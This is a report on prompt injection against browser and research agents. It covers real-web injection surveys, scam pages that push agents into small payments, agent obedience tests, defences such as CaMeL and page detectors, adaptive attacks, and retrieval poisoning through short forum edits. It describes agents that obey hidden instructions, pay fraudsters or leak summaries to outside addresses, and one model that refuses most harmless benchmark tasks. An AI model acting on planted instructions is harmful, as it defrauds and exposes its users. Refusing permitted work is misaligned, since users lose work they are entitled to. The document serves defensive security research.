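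Kohlbrenner told the University of Washington that "browser agents aren't ready for the public", even for fairly savvy users, if the browser holds their logins. The researchers recommend in their paper that people avoid these agents for now, but on their advice page they urge only caution. Willison (2025) was more pessimistic in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*. He expected that nobody could build an agentic browser extension safely, although he credited Anthropic with being open about the risks.

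The vendors accept that the risk exists but argue that they can manage it. In a statement quoted by Willison, OpenAI describes trust in the agent as a long-term goal. For now, OpenAI and its competitors rely on several limits. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI found and fixed 16 critical weaknesses before it launched ChatGPT Agent. It also reports that OpenAI restricted the agent's terminal to fetching material from the web, although the ShadowLeak attack required only a fetch.

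Confirmation prompts can stop attacks, but only if people read them. One stood between Manifold's forged request and the user's mail, and LayerX believes a prompt would have stopped its own attack. However, Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research showing that users often miss or ignore security warnings, which is consistent with Anthropic's finding about coding agents.

Limits on which sites an agent can use are harder to weaken. Anthropic blocks Claude from some sensitive sites, such as banks, which would protect the homeowner's bank balance. But it can't reasonably block webmail, because reading Gmail is one of the extension's built-in tasks. Google instead tries to restrict Gemini to sites related to the task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner could not tell how Chrome decides which sites are related, or whether a hostile page could influence the decision.

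A logged-out mode offers the most protection for research. Atlas could run its agent without the user's cookies, so the bank's website would show it only the public pages. The Washington researchers tested Atlas in its logged-in mode, and their attack shows the harm that mode can allow. An agent comparing heat pumps rarely needs the user's accounts, and running it logged out removes most of what a thief could take. Logged-out mode would not help someone who wants the agent to book the installer or search old emails for a quote, and such tasks are much of what the vendors are selling.

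On this evidence, Kohlbrenner's judgement seems right for an agent that is logged in and free to visit any site, even allowing for the improvement in models since February. It would be unfair to judge Firefox's agent by Claude's or Comet's results. Trail of Bits recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest a separate agent for each site, with the browser tracking where each piece of information came from. But a homeowner who asks whether the bank's loan would cover the installer's quote wants the agent to carry information from one site to another. The browser would have to allow that transfer and still refuse the one a stranger on the forum asked for.

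## Hidden instructions found on real web pages

Researchers testing products wrote the hostile emails and pages described so far. In 2026, several teams searched the public web for prompt injections that other people had planted. They found thousands of pages with instructions for AI systems, most of which were requests for nonsense or attempts to keep AI programs away. Some were attempts at fraud, but no team documented an agent that obeyed such instructions and cost its user money.

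An instruction planted on a web page has no effect unless an agent reads and follows it. Even then, it may only produce a silly summary and cause no loss.

### How many pages contain them

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) report the largest count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a free archive of public web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. This sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, which are roughly websites. Two reviewers then sorted the matches, partly by rule and partly by hand, and kept only text that worked as an instruction to a machine. They discarded more than half of the matches, because the same phrases also occur in tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection.

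That left 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The pages belonged to only 285 hosts. The team also searched Censys and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected servers, which raised the total to 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts. These extra finds can't be used to estimate how common such pages are, because the team retrieved only pages that already contained the phrases. The same line appears on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts, so a single operator or piece of software might account for about half of them.

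About 87% of the instructions were invisible to human readers. Most were in parts of a page that browsers never display, and only 236 were in plain view. Invisibility alone is weak evidence of bad intent, since a note for machines doesn't need to appear on screen.

In the Common Crawl sample, website owners had placed about 80% of the instructions. Only 220 instructions, on 127 pages, were in visitors' comments and similar contributions. Hostile comments like the one in the heat-pump forum therefore seem to be rare, at least on sites that can be read without logging in.

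Google searched several monthly editions of the same archive and published its findings in April 2026. It looked for common phrases, used its Gemini model to judge whether the text was out of place on the page, and had people check the results. It reported that the injections it classed as malicious increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gave no total, so the increase could be a few pages or thousands.

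Security companies have published individual cases. In March, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described twelve cases it had found while monitoring the web. In April, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* described ten pages that the security company Forcepoint had found by searching for four stock phrases. Neither company disclosed how many pages it had searched.

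### What the writers wanted

More than half of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found, 8,469 in all, asked for garbage such as random numbers or endless repetition. The researchers class these as attacks, but they also conclude that much of this text targets programs that copy websites in bulk. Website owners who add it may just want to spoil the copy.

Another 4,093 instructions told AI systems to leave personal or copyrighted material alone, and 3,096 were meant to expose bots, for example by asking any AI that fills in a form to include an odd word. A product, website or job candidate was promoted in 1,521, and only 13 asked for confidential information. An instruction can belong to more than one group. About two-thirds of the pages for which the team found an archived copy already carried an injection a year earlier, in October 2024. That was before OpenAI launched deep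 research, so research agents are very unlikely to have been the original target.

Google found a similar mixture. Some site owners planted pranks that changed an assistant's tone, and others wanted AI summaries to include useful context. Businesses asked assistants to recommend them over competitors. One site tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. The few attempts at data theft were crude, and Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

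The promotional text continues an old practice. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, points out that website owners were hiding white text on white pages to fool search engines 25 years ago. Sellers can also try to sway an agent through ordinary wording that contains no instructions.

Much of the text addressed to AI agents is not an attack. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) examined headers, the technical notes that web servers send with their pages. The scan covered 217 million responses and found 7,959 sites with headers aimed at AI agents, but only 30 injection attempts. Signals Corps, the security company that published the study, also checked 113,457 sites for files written for AI readers and found two injection attempts.

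The security companies' labels can make a page sound more dangerous than it is. Unit 42 grades an injection by its aim rather than its chance of working, so a one-line request that an AI delete its database counts as "critical". Sewani classes a request for a poem about corn as part of a denial-of-service attack. On another of Forcepoint's ten pages, a label in the code reads "AI funnies". Sewani suspects the label is meant as cover, but the simpler explanation is that it was a joke.

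### Pages that try to steal or deceive

Other pages are plainly dishonest. Unit 42's most elaborate case is a scam advertisement for "military" glasses, first reported in December 2025. The scammers hid 24 injections in the page to make an AI system that reviews advertisements approve it, since a rejected advertisement would earn them nothing. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes programs the company found on its network in March, which contained text meant to mislead its detection systems. Both cases target AI systems that screen content rather than research agents.

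Unit 42 and Forcepoint both list a site with hidden instructions for an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal. Sewani takes the exact amount and detailed steps as proof that the instructions' author meant the attack to work. That is possible, but the agent would need access to a well-funded account and freedom to spend from it, and a payment of that size would be hard to miss.

The sites in Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a July report from another security company, look better thought out. One posed as documentation for programming software. Its hidden text presented a $3 licence key, payable by card or in cryptocurrency, as the fix for an error. The visible page asked human programmers for the same payment. Zscaler traced the site to an account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with ten projects, each linking to a similar website.

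According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, these other sites also asked for small payments, for example to settle a copyright dispute. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the low prices may be deliberate, because a charge of $1 to $5 is unlikely to trigger a fraud alert and fits within AI agents' typical spending limits.

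Zscaler found a second operation, which imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It used hidden text to instruct AI systems to treat the fake site as the official one and rank it first. This threat is more relevant to a research agent, which may be unable to pay for anything but can easily put a false link in a report.

### Whether agents obey

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions they had found on 13 models. Each model was asked to summarise the pages containing the instructions, and received each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). Small models reading plain text followed it most often, in 8% of runs. Plain text removes the formatting that shows an instruction was hidden, so the instruction looks like any other sentence. The closed commercial models followed it in 5 of 800 runs.

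Some of the other low rates make the models look better than they are, because the pages were often too long for them to produce a usable summary. In six runs, a model identified the planted instruction and followed it anyway. The test measured only whether an instruction changed a summary, not whether an agent with tools would have acted on it.

Luo and colleagues ran a test that was closer to the work of a research agent. They compared several kinds of attack in 3,520 research runs in a closed test environment and found that planted instructions had almost no effect on the reports.

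Zscaler gave its test agent far more freedom. The agent could browse, make payments without a spending limit and decide how to use its tools, though no real money was at stake. It paid for the fake licence with 4 of the 26 models tested: two Llama models from 2024, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the 26 accepted the fake DeBank site when they could compare it with the real one. Without that comparison, GPT-5.4 accepted it in one set-up and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another.

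Zscaler says these results demonstrate "measurable real-world impact". The websites were real, but the agent was Zscaler's own, and it lacked the spending limit and human approval that could have stopped the payment. The test shows that some agents could fall for the scam, but it doesn't show that any had done so outside the test.

### Whether anyone lost money

Zscaler also checked the cryptocurrency account named on the fake software site. It had received payments, but SC Media reports that none matched the amount the site requested, so there is no sign that any agent paid that way. But the site also took cards, and card payments would not appear in the public record of cryptocurrency transfers that Zscaler could check.

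An AI-generated entry in the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) states that the two operations caused financial losses, but Zscaler's report identifies no victim or loss. Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which an attack like the scam advertisement succeeded against an AI reviewer in actual use. Sewani writes that all ten of Forcepoint's cases end in a real-world action, but gives no example of an agent taking one.

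Small losses could have gone unnoticed, since few people would investigate a $3 charge for software. One site in Unit 42's list had a hidden instruction meant to make agents recommend a particular spa, and a user who got the wrong recommendation because of it would have even less reason to suspect anything.

### Why the totals cannot be added

| Source | What was searched | What was counted | Number found |
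|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl | Text that works as an instruction to an AI system | 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages |
| Google | Monthly editions of Common Crawl, 2 to 3 billion pages each | Text that Gemini and human reviewers judged to be an injection | Not published |
| Unit 42 | Its own monitoring data, amount not given | Pages with injections, graded by aim | 12 cases described |
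| Sewani | Live websites, number not given | Pages with stock phrases that Forcepoint judged to be attacks | 10 pages |
| Zscaler | Not given | Malicious sites aimed at AI agents | 2 operations, 11 sites |
| Andrews | 217 million web responses | Injection attempts in servers' technical notes | 30 attempts |

These figures measure different things, and some include the same cases. Besides the $5,000 site, a page selling running shoes appears in both Unit 42's and Zscaler's lists. One of Forcepoint's ten cases is a site whose hidden text told AI systems to send people there. Khodayari and colleagues found a very similar request 1,262 times on 359 pages of a single host. This is probably the same site, in which case Forcepoint counted it once and Khodayari and colleagues counted it more than a thousand times.

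The search methods also produce different results. Plainly visible text was the most common way to deliver an injection in Unit 42's data, at 37.8%, while Khodayari and colleagues found hardly any injections delivered that way. Unit 42's own text and chart give different shares for attempts to get past AI moderators.

There is also no shared definition of an injection. Unit 42's article, for example, opens with a note telling AI agents not to obey the examples in it, and that note could count as an injection under a broad definition. All of these searches can also miss many injections. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, and neither it nor a search of public websites covers private email, the route ShadowLeak used. A site could also show its instructions only to AI agents and give an ordinary crawler a clean page. Khodayari and colleagues therefore describe their count as a lower bound.

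### A nuisance or the start of a criminal method?

The more alarming reports come from companies that sell security. Palo Alto Networks, Forcepoint and Zscaler all say in their reports that their products protect customers against the pages they describe, and Signals Corps sells security for AI agents. Google has an interest in stressing the threat, because it sells security services, but also in playing it down, because it wants people to trust Gemini with the web. The companies list the pages' addresses, so the existence of the pages is not in doubt. The sales motive is more of a reason to be wary of words such as "weaponized", which both Unit 42 and Sewani use.

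Most of the hidden instructions people have planted so far are a minor nuisance. They are repetitive (54 templates account for 95% of those Khodayari and colleagues found), and current models usually ignore them. Google also found mostly pranks and experiments by individual website owners.

But Google expects the attacks to grow in number and sophistication, because agents can now do more that is useful to a thief and attackers can automate their own work. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. The ten linked payment sites suggest that at least one person already considers them worth some effort.

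The number of pages with hidden instructions is a poor measure of the danger, because a thief needs only one page that ranks well in searches and an agent that can spend money without asking. The evidence suggests that criminals are starting to use hidden instructions, but nobody has shown that doing so makes money. Card companies and the makers of agents are best placed to find out, since they can see which payments an agent made and which page it had just read.

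## CaMeL and other defences against hidden instructions

Developers can protect an agent from planted instructions by teaching its model to ignore them or by screening pages before the model reads them. They can also design the agent so that a model that follows them can do little harm. The best-known example of this last approach is Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL stops almost every attack in tests, but agents that use it complete fewer tasks, and it suits research less well than most other work.

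### One task, step by step

Suppose an employee asks an agent to read three suppliers' pages about heat pumps and email a summary to a colleague, Anna. In an ordinary agent, one model reads both the request and the pages, then decides what to do next. A hidden instruction on a page could cause the model to send the summary, or more valuable information, to a stranger.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how CaMeL divides the work between two models and a program called an interpreter. The planning model receives the employee's request but never the pages. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the three pages, gets a summary of them, looks up Anna's address in the firm's directory, and sends her the summary. The model finishes the program before the agent opens any page.

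The reading model then receives the pages. It has no tools, so it can't send mail or open a website. If a supplier's page contains an instruction to forward the summary to someone else, the worst the model can do is return a bad summary. The interpreter stores its output under a name such as "summary", and the planning model never receives the contents.

The interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source. It marks the summary as material from outside websites and Anna's address as an entry in the firm's directory. These tags, called capabilities, can also record who may read a value. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. If the policy allows mail only to addresses from the directory, Anna's address passes. The supplier's page could not change the recipient, because its text went into the summary and the program takes the address from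 the directory.

The check matters more when the address has to come from a web page. Suppose the employee had asked the agent to write to the sales contact on a supplier's website. The reading model would have to find the address, and a hidden instruction could make it return the attacker's. Willison, who proposed the two-model arrangement in 2023, credits the DeepMind paper with showing him this flaw. CaMeL would still tag the address as text from an outside site, so the interpreter would block the email or require the employee's approval. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) lists altered recipients and file names among the changes that CaMeL blocks in this way.

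A supplier could still mislead Anna, because CaMeL controls where the summary goes but does not check whether it is true. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) also points out that CaMeL does not inspect the final text a person reads. If the summary repeated an instruction planted in a page, Anna might carry it out herself.

### The cost in unfinished tasks

Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, chat, banking and travel software, and 35 attacker goals. Tallam and Miller report a 67% completion rate for CaMeL. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), only two attacks succeeded in the original evaluation, and neither shows much of a weakness. One involved a payment directed by a document, which CaMeL's designers had excluded from the threats it covers. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word,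 and AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack.

CaMeL has completed far fewer tasks in other teams' tests. When *SecureClaw* (2026) reran it on AgentDojo, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw's own system completed 59, but a few attacks succeeded. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that much of CaMeL's protection came from runs that never finished the user's task. In 5,581 runs, CaMeL stopped the attack but left the task undone, and in 4,706 of those the agent had used at most two tools before it stopped.

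Both papers propose rival systems, and neither ran CaMeL exactly as its designers had. Part of the gap may arise because AgentDojo's tool descriptions omit the format of each tool's output. CaMeL's planning model needs the exact format in advance, because it must write code to handle the output before seeing any. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, added the missing descriptions to their tests, as CaMeL's designers had done.

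Even then, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points when Peters-Gill and colleagues ran five models on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step professional work. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points. Stronger models are evidently better at planning without seeing the data, so the loss should keep shrinking as models improve, but more than one task in eight is still a lot to lose in a product that people pay to get work done.

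Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies, so their results leave out the problems that policies cause. *The LLMbda Calculus* compared CaMeL with and without policies. Without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one of the models tested. With them, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the completion rate fell sharply.

Somebody also has to write and update those policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he finds such rules hard enough to think through himself. A strict policy also produces more requests for approval. Tallam and Miller add that a firm with hundreds of tools would need hundreds of policies, and that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls. They warn that timing and other indirect signals could reveal private data without breaking any rule.

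### Later systems

Many research products divide a question among several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that giving each agent its own CaMeL does not protect the group. In their test, the user asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of fictional job applicants on Slack. One agent fetched the applicants' details from a database that contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent had the details summarised and passed them to a third agent to send.

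The first two agents correctly treated the planted text as data. But the coordinating agent put the summary inside its message to the third agent, which took the entire message as a request from its user. The third agent sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed it to an outside address, even though every agent had followed CaMeL's rules.

The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, makes agents pass instructions and data to each other separately. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo adapted for groups of agents, with 949 attacked tasks per model. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL reduced the task completion rate by a further 3.2 points.

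Other systems try to catch a bad plan earlier. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that checks CaMeL's program before it runs. For example, a policy might require a manager's approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only on reaching that step, perhaps after a long analysis. CaMeLoT rejects the plan at the start and reports which sequence of steps broke the rule, so that the planning model can write a better plan.

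In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the Scala compiler to do some of the interpreter's work. The agent writes its actions as Scala code, and the compiler rejects any code that could pass protected data to the network or to an unauthorised file. A web page can still influence the agent, but any code the agent writes as a result must still pass the compiler's checks. The researchers report no significant loss in task performance, and existing agents can connect to the system without modification.

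*Kairos* (2026) describes a system that enforces security where an agent's actions reach the outside world. With GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo, it cut the attack success rate from 28.3% to 1.3%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell only from 87.0% to 84.6%. If these results hold elsewhere, the system offers a far better trade-off between security and task completion than CaMeL does. But the figures come from the system's own designers, on a benchmark that has been public since 2024.

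### Training models to resist

Most people's protection today comes from the model's training. Developers train models on many examples of planted instructions so that they keep to the user's request. Newer models resist these attacks much better than older ones. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested models without CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of runs with GPT-4.1 and 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the well-known benchmark with attacks.

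The developers' own figures suggest similar progress. ChatGPT agent's model resisted 67% of data-theft attempts in July 2025, and 720 attacks on Anthropic's coding agent failed a year later. But the tests used different attacks and products, so the figures cannot show which company is ahead.

The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government bodies that test AI. Contestants made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents without the user noticing, and succeeded at least once against every model.

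Training can also have unwanted effects. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) compared a Llama model with SecAlign, a version trained to resist prompt injection. In one test, the user asked only for a summary of emails that falsely claimed the assistant had permission to reply. The ordinary model replied in 54.0% of cases and SecAlign in 88.2%. In another test, both models refused to act on planted instructions, but SecAlign reported only 54.6% of them to the user, compared with 89.8% for the ordinary model. Both are older open models, so current commercial ones may not share the problem.

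### Screening pages first

A detector reads each page before the agent does and flags suspected injections. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, helped to build BrowseSafe, a collection of 14,719 test pages. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to that collection, which has 38,675 pairs of pages. The pages in each pair are the same except that one contains an injection, so a detector can't score well just by learning which subjects or writing styles tend to go with attacks.

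In 32,187 of the pairs, the injection came from a live website that a browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers started with 1.09 million pages that a classifier or a search for typical phrases had flagged. Three AI models then judged only 58,036 of them (5.3%) to contain real injections, though this is still six times the number of pages that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl.

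Chen and colleagues trained two small detectors on part of the collection, one for text and one for screenshots, and tested them on the rest. The table compares the text detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, with general models on the same task. The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and 100 is perfect. Markdown is a simplified text version of a page.

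| Detector | F1 on HTML | Clean HTML pages flagged | Clean Markdown pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3 | 1.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6 | 14.3% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3 | 21.0% | 21.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.5 | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9 | 66.9% | 68.7% |

At these rates, if a research agent opened 100 clean pages, BrowseSafe-Guard would wrongly block between one and seven of them, and GPT-6 Astra would wrongly block about 15. Ordinary pages may cause fewer false alarms than the test pages, which the researchers built to resemble attacked ones. The agent could instead ask the user about each flagged page, but that would bring back the stream of warnings that people ignore.

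BrowseSafe-Guard also had the advantage of training on pages from the same collection as the test. Detectors often do much worse on unfamiliar material. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the original BrowseSafe detector on their own pages. It raised no false alarms but caught only 19.4% of the attacks. It may have missed some because it reads only text, and some attacks appeared only in screenshots. GPT-5.4, a general model, caught 92.1%.

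WARD checks both the page's code and a screenshot. Cao and colleagues trained it on 177,585 samples, almost evenly divided between harmless and hostile, from 709 web addresses and ten imitation platforms such as email and social media. Because a detector is also a language model, a page can contain instructions addressed to it, so they included such pages in WARD's training. They report that WARD caught nearly all attacks in unfamiliar test sets, with few false alarms, and that it doesn't slow the agent down because the two run at the same time.

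A model that can detect an injection may still follow it. Chen and colleagues found that some models flagged a page when asked to look for injections but followed the injected instructions on the same page when working on a task. A high detection score therefore does not show that an agent built on the same model is safe.

### When the attacker adjusts to the defence

Most of these results come from fixed sets of attacks, but a real attacker can study a defence and try something else when an attack fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking in this way. They used automated searches and a competition with more than 500 participants, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12. The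 researchers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had no obvious reason to make model defences look weak.

Newer work has had similar results. Chen and colleagues had a program revise their collected injections according to how each agent responded. Attacks that had worked on only a few per cent of tasks succeeded on an average of 78.8% after revision. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's program wrote emails intended to make an assistant send a reply its user had not authorised. The original emails worked against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 0.67% of cases, and the revised ones in 96.7%.

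These programs could see how the agent reacted and try again, which many attackers can't do with a stranger's agent. But anyone can buy access to the same product and practise on it, and the best emails written against Claude also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases without further changes. Cao and colleagues trained WARD against an attacker that kept adapting, and report that it held up well. However, they built that attacker themselves, and given the history of this field, it seems wise to wait for tests against attackers built by others.

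CaMeL's main protection works however persuasive the attacker is, because the planning model does not read text from outside sources such as a supplier's page. An attacker who knows the design has to target whatever the plan does not specify, such as the content of a summary.

### Why one per cent is too much

A research agent gives an attacker many chances. Suppose each hostile page has a 1% chance of hijacking the agent, and the agent reads 50 of them. The chance that it resists all 50 is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so the chance that at least one page hijacks the agent is about 39%.

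This assumes that the pages succeed or fail independently. If all 50 contain the same text, a model that resists the first will probably resist the rest, and the risk stays closer to 1%. An attacker would therefore do better with varied pages. Hostile pages seem to be rare, so few people's agents will ever open 50 in one session, but the same arithmetic applies to 50 users who each open one, and the attacker may not care which of them is affected.

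A perfect test score does not remove the problem either. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, but they calculate that its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.4%. At that rate, an agent that reads 50 independent pages containing attacks would have about an 18% chance of failing at least once. The researchers also caution that their result covers only the kinds of attack in the benchmark.

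### Can prompt injection be solved?

OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian offer an argument for that view. They reject the usual account of the problem as instructions hidden in data, because much of what an agent reads is supposed to influence what it does. For example, an email might ask for a travel refund and say that the head of department has approved it. The email contains no suspicious command, and whether the agent should act on it depends on whether the approval is real.

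Suppose the agent has the same information whether an approval is real or invented by an attacker. It must then pay with the same probability, *p*, in both cases, so it falls for the fraud with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the real claim with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other. A design like CaMeL can avoid the fraud by ignoring anything the email claims, but then it also ignores real approvals.

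The proof holds only if the agent cannot tell the two situations apart. An agent could do this by asking the head of department, checking the firm's records or requiring a digital signature. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this and say that defences are not futile, but they argue that each check covers only some claims and an attacker can invent others. That seems right for an agent that works entirely alone, but the problem is less worrying for one that has to stop and verify before the few actions that could do serious harm.

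The argument for accepting the risk depends on such layers. OpenAI, for example, combines a trained model with link checks, confirmations and Lockdown Mode. Clear instructions from the user also help. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents an email thread that mixed a permitted task with an unapproved message to an outsider. GPT-5.4 sent the message in 34% of cases, but never when the user had said that outside messages needed approval. The same rule cut the rate for the older GPT-5.2 from 65% to 12%.

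Willison objects to relying on defences that work only most of the time, because attackers will look for whatever they miss. The objection is strongest when a single successful attack would be disastrous, such as when an agent can read a mailbox full of passwords. A low failure rate may well be acceptable for an agent that can only read public pages.

Tallam and Miller propose matching CaMeL's checks to the stakes of each action. They draw on *Zero Trust Architecture*, guidance that the US standards agency NIST published in 2020, before agents of this kind existed, and which they describe as making checks stricter or looser according to an action's sensitivity and circumstances. Their proposal has three levels. The agent could read public material after a basic check, would need a quick confirmation to move a user's file based on untrusted text, and would need multi-factor approval to send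 an email or transfer money.

Google's first principle for agents is that every agent must have a clearly defined human controller. According to the passage Willison quotes, the system must also reliably distinguish the controller's instructions from any other text. This is sensible, but language models have so far failed to make this distinction reliably, so the rest of the system has to compensate.

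### Research needs plans that change

A fixed plan works for emailing Anna because the steps are known in advance, but it works less well when the agent has to look at something before deciding what to do. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planning model couldn't see the screen, so it had to write a branch for everything that might appear there, such as a cookie notice or a login page. The programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo. About half of each plan went unused in a given run.

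The best of these agents kept 57% of the performance of strong commercial models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. They were vulnerable to an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. A page cannot add a step to the plan, but it can affect which of the existing branches the agent takes by misleading the reading model about what is on the screen. In one test, an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice led the agent to another website.

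Unlike cookie notices, the findings that matter most in research are often unpredictable. The homeowner's agent looked up radiators only because a forum thread mentioned them, and a planning model that hadn't seen the thread would have had no reason to include them in its plan.

The planning model could include a general step that tells the reading model to pick out new topics and search for them. The plan would stay fixed, but whoever wrote the forum thread would choose the agent's next search. The planning model could instead read the findings and write a new plan, but this would expose it to untrusted text, which CaMeL is designed to prevent. Fides, a related design, lets the planning model work one step at a time but hides the tools' results from it. Foerster and colleagues say that both designs have fundamental difficulty with tasks in which untrusted material determines the next steps.

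Some designers accept the loss. A 2025 paper on design patterns for secure agents, which Willison quotes, proposes deliberately preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks. For research, a developer could instead split the work between an agent that explores the web freely, without access to a mailbox or other private sources, and a fixed program that delivers its report. Hidden instructions then couldn't make the agent leak private data or change the report's recipient. The forum's members could still influence what the agent looked into and what it concluded, even without planting an instruction.

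## A 13-word edit to a forum page that reaches research reports

A forum member can mislead a research agent without giving it instructions, by adding a false recommendation to a page it is likely to read. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested this attack at Cornell Tech in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) and named it Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP). They added about 13 words promoting an invented product or service to one page per topic. Between 22% and 37% of the reports then named that product or service, depending on the agent.

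The target pages were all user-generated pages, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles, that members of the public can add to or edit.

### Why an existing page is worth more than a new one

A new page about heat pumps has to compete with manufacturers, newspapers and government sites for a place in the search results. A popular forum thread already has a place, so an attacker who comments there doesn't need to compete with the search engine, as Luo and colleagues put it.

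Zhang and colleagues found that a single thread can matter even to an agent that writes dozens of its own queries. They gave three agents 176 questions in 11 groups, with each group on a single topic such as antivirus software or brunch in Detroit. User-generated pages made up 17% to 23% of what the agents retrieved, and the same ones appeared repeatedly. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners. Questions about weight-loss supplements were an exception, probably because health authorities' sites dominate those results.

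An experiment on the live web also suggests that location matters. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) published posts on harmless topics and tracked whether ten AI search products cited them. These products write short cited answers rather than long reports. When posts about a concept the researchers had invented were on sites the products already cited often, eight of the ten products cited the concept within seven days. On a self-hosted site, 40 posts about another topic got no citations in a week.

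### How the researchers ran the attack

Zhang and colleagues attacked STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, three research agents with public code. The agents used real Google results and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. A program called GEOSTORM ran between each agent and the search service. If a search returned the target page, GEOSTORM added the planted text to the result before passing it on, leaving the real page unchanged. Otherwise it did nothing, so the attacker could not force the page into the results.

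Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who could post like any other member and use the same search engine as the agent, but who did not know the user's question, the agent's queries, the model or how the agent chose its evidence. Their experiment gave the attacker slightly more information. They picked each target from pages the agents had retrieved in earlier runs, which an outsider could not see, and they showed 80% of the questions on the topic to the model that wrote the planted text.

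The 13-word figure also depends on how these agents read Reddit. Reddit blocks them from loading its threads, so they see only the snippet of about 25 words in each search result. The researchers added their text to that snippet. On the real web, the search engine chooses the snippet, and a new comment may never appear in it.

A second test avoided this problem by giving the agents full threads, with about 130 planted words at the end of up to three of them. The planted text was at most 4% of what the agents retrieved, yet 18% to 31% of all reports named the invented product. This result is less striking than the 13-word one but more convincing. Neither test accounted for moderators, who might delete the comment, or for the delay before a search engine indexes it.

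Zhang and colleagues did not attack OpenAI's or Google's research agents because that would have required planting false text on the live web, which they considered unethical. They could examine only which pages those products cited, not which ones they retrieved. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% (three of 748) of those from OpenAI's agent. OpenAI's agent may have avoided such pages, or read them without citing them. Gemini looks more exposed, but the study does not show that a planted comment would work on either product.

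### Retrieved, cited and believed

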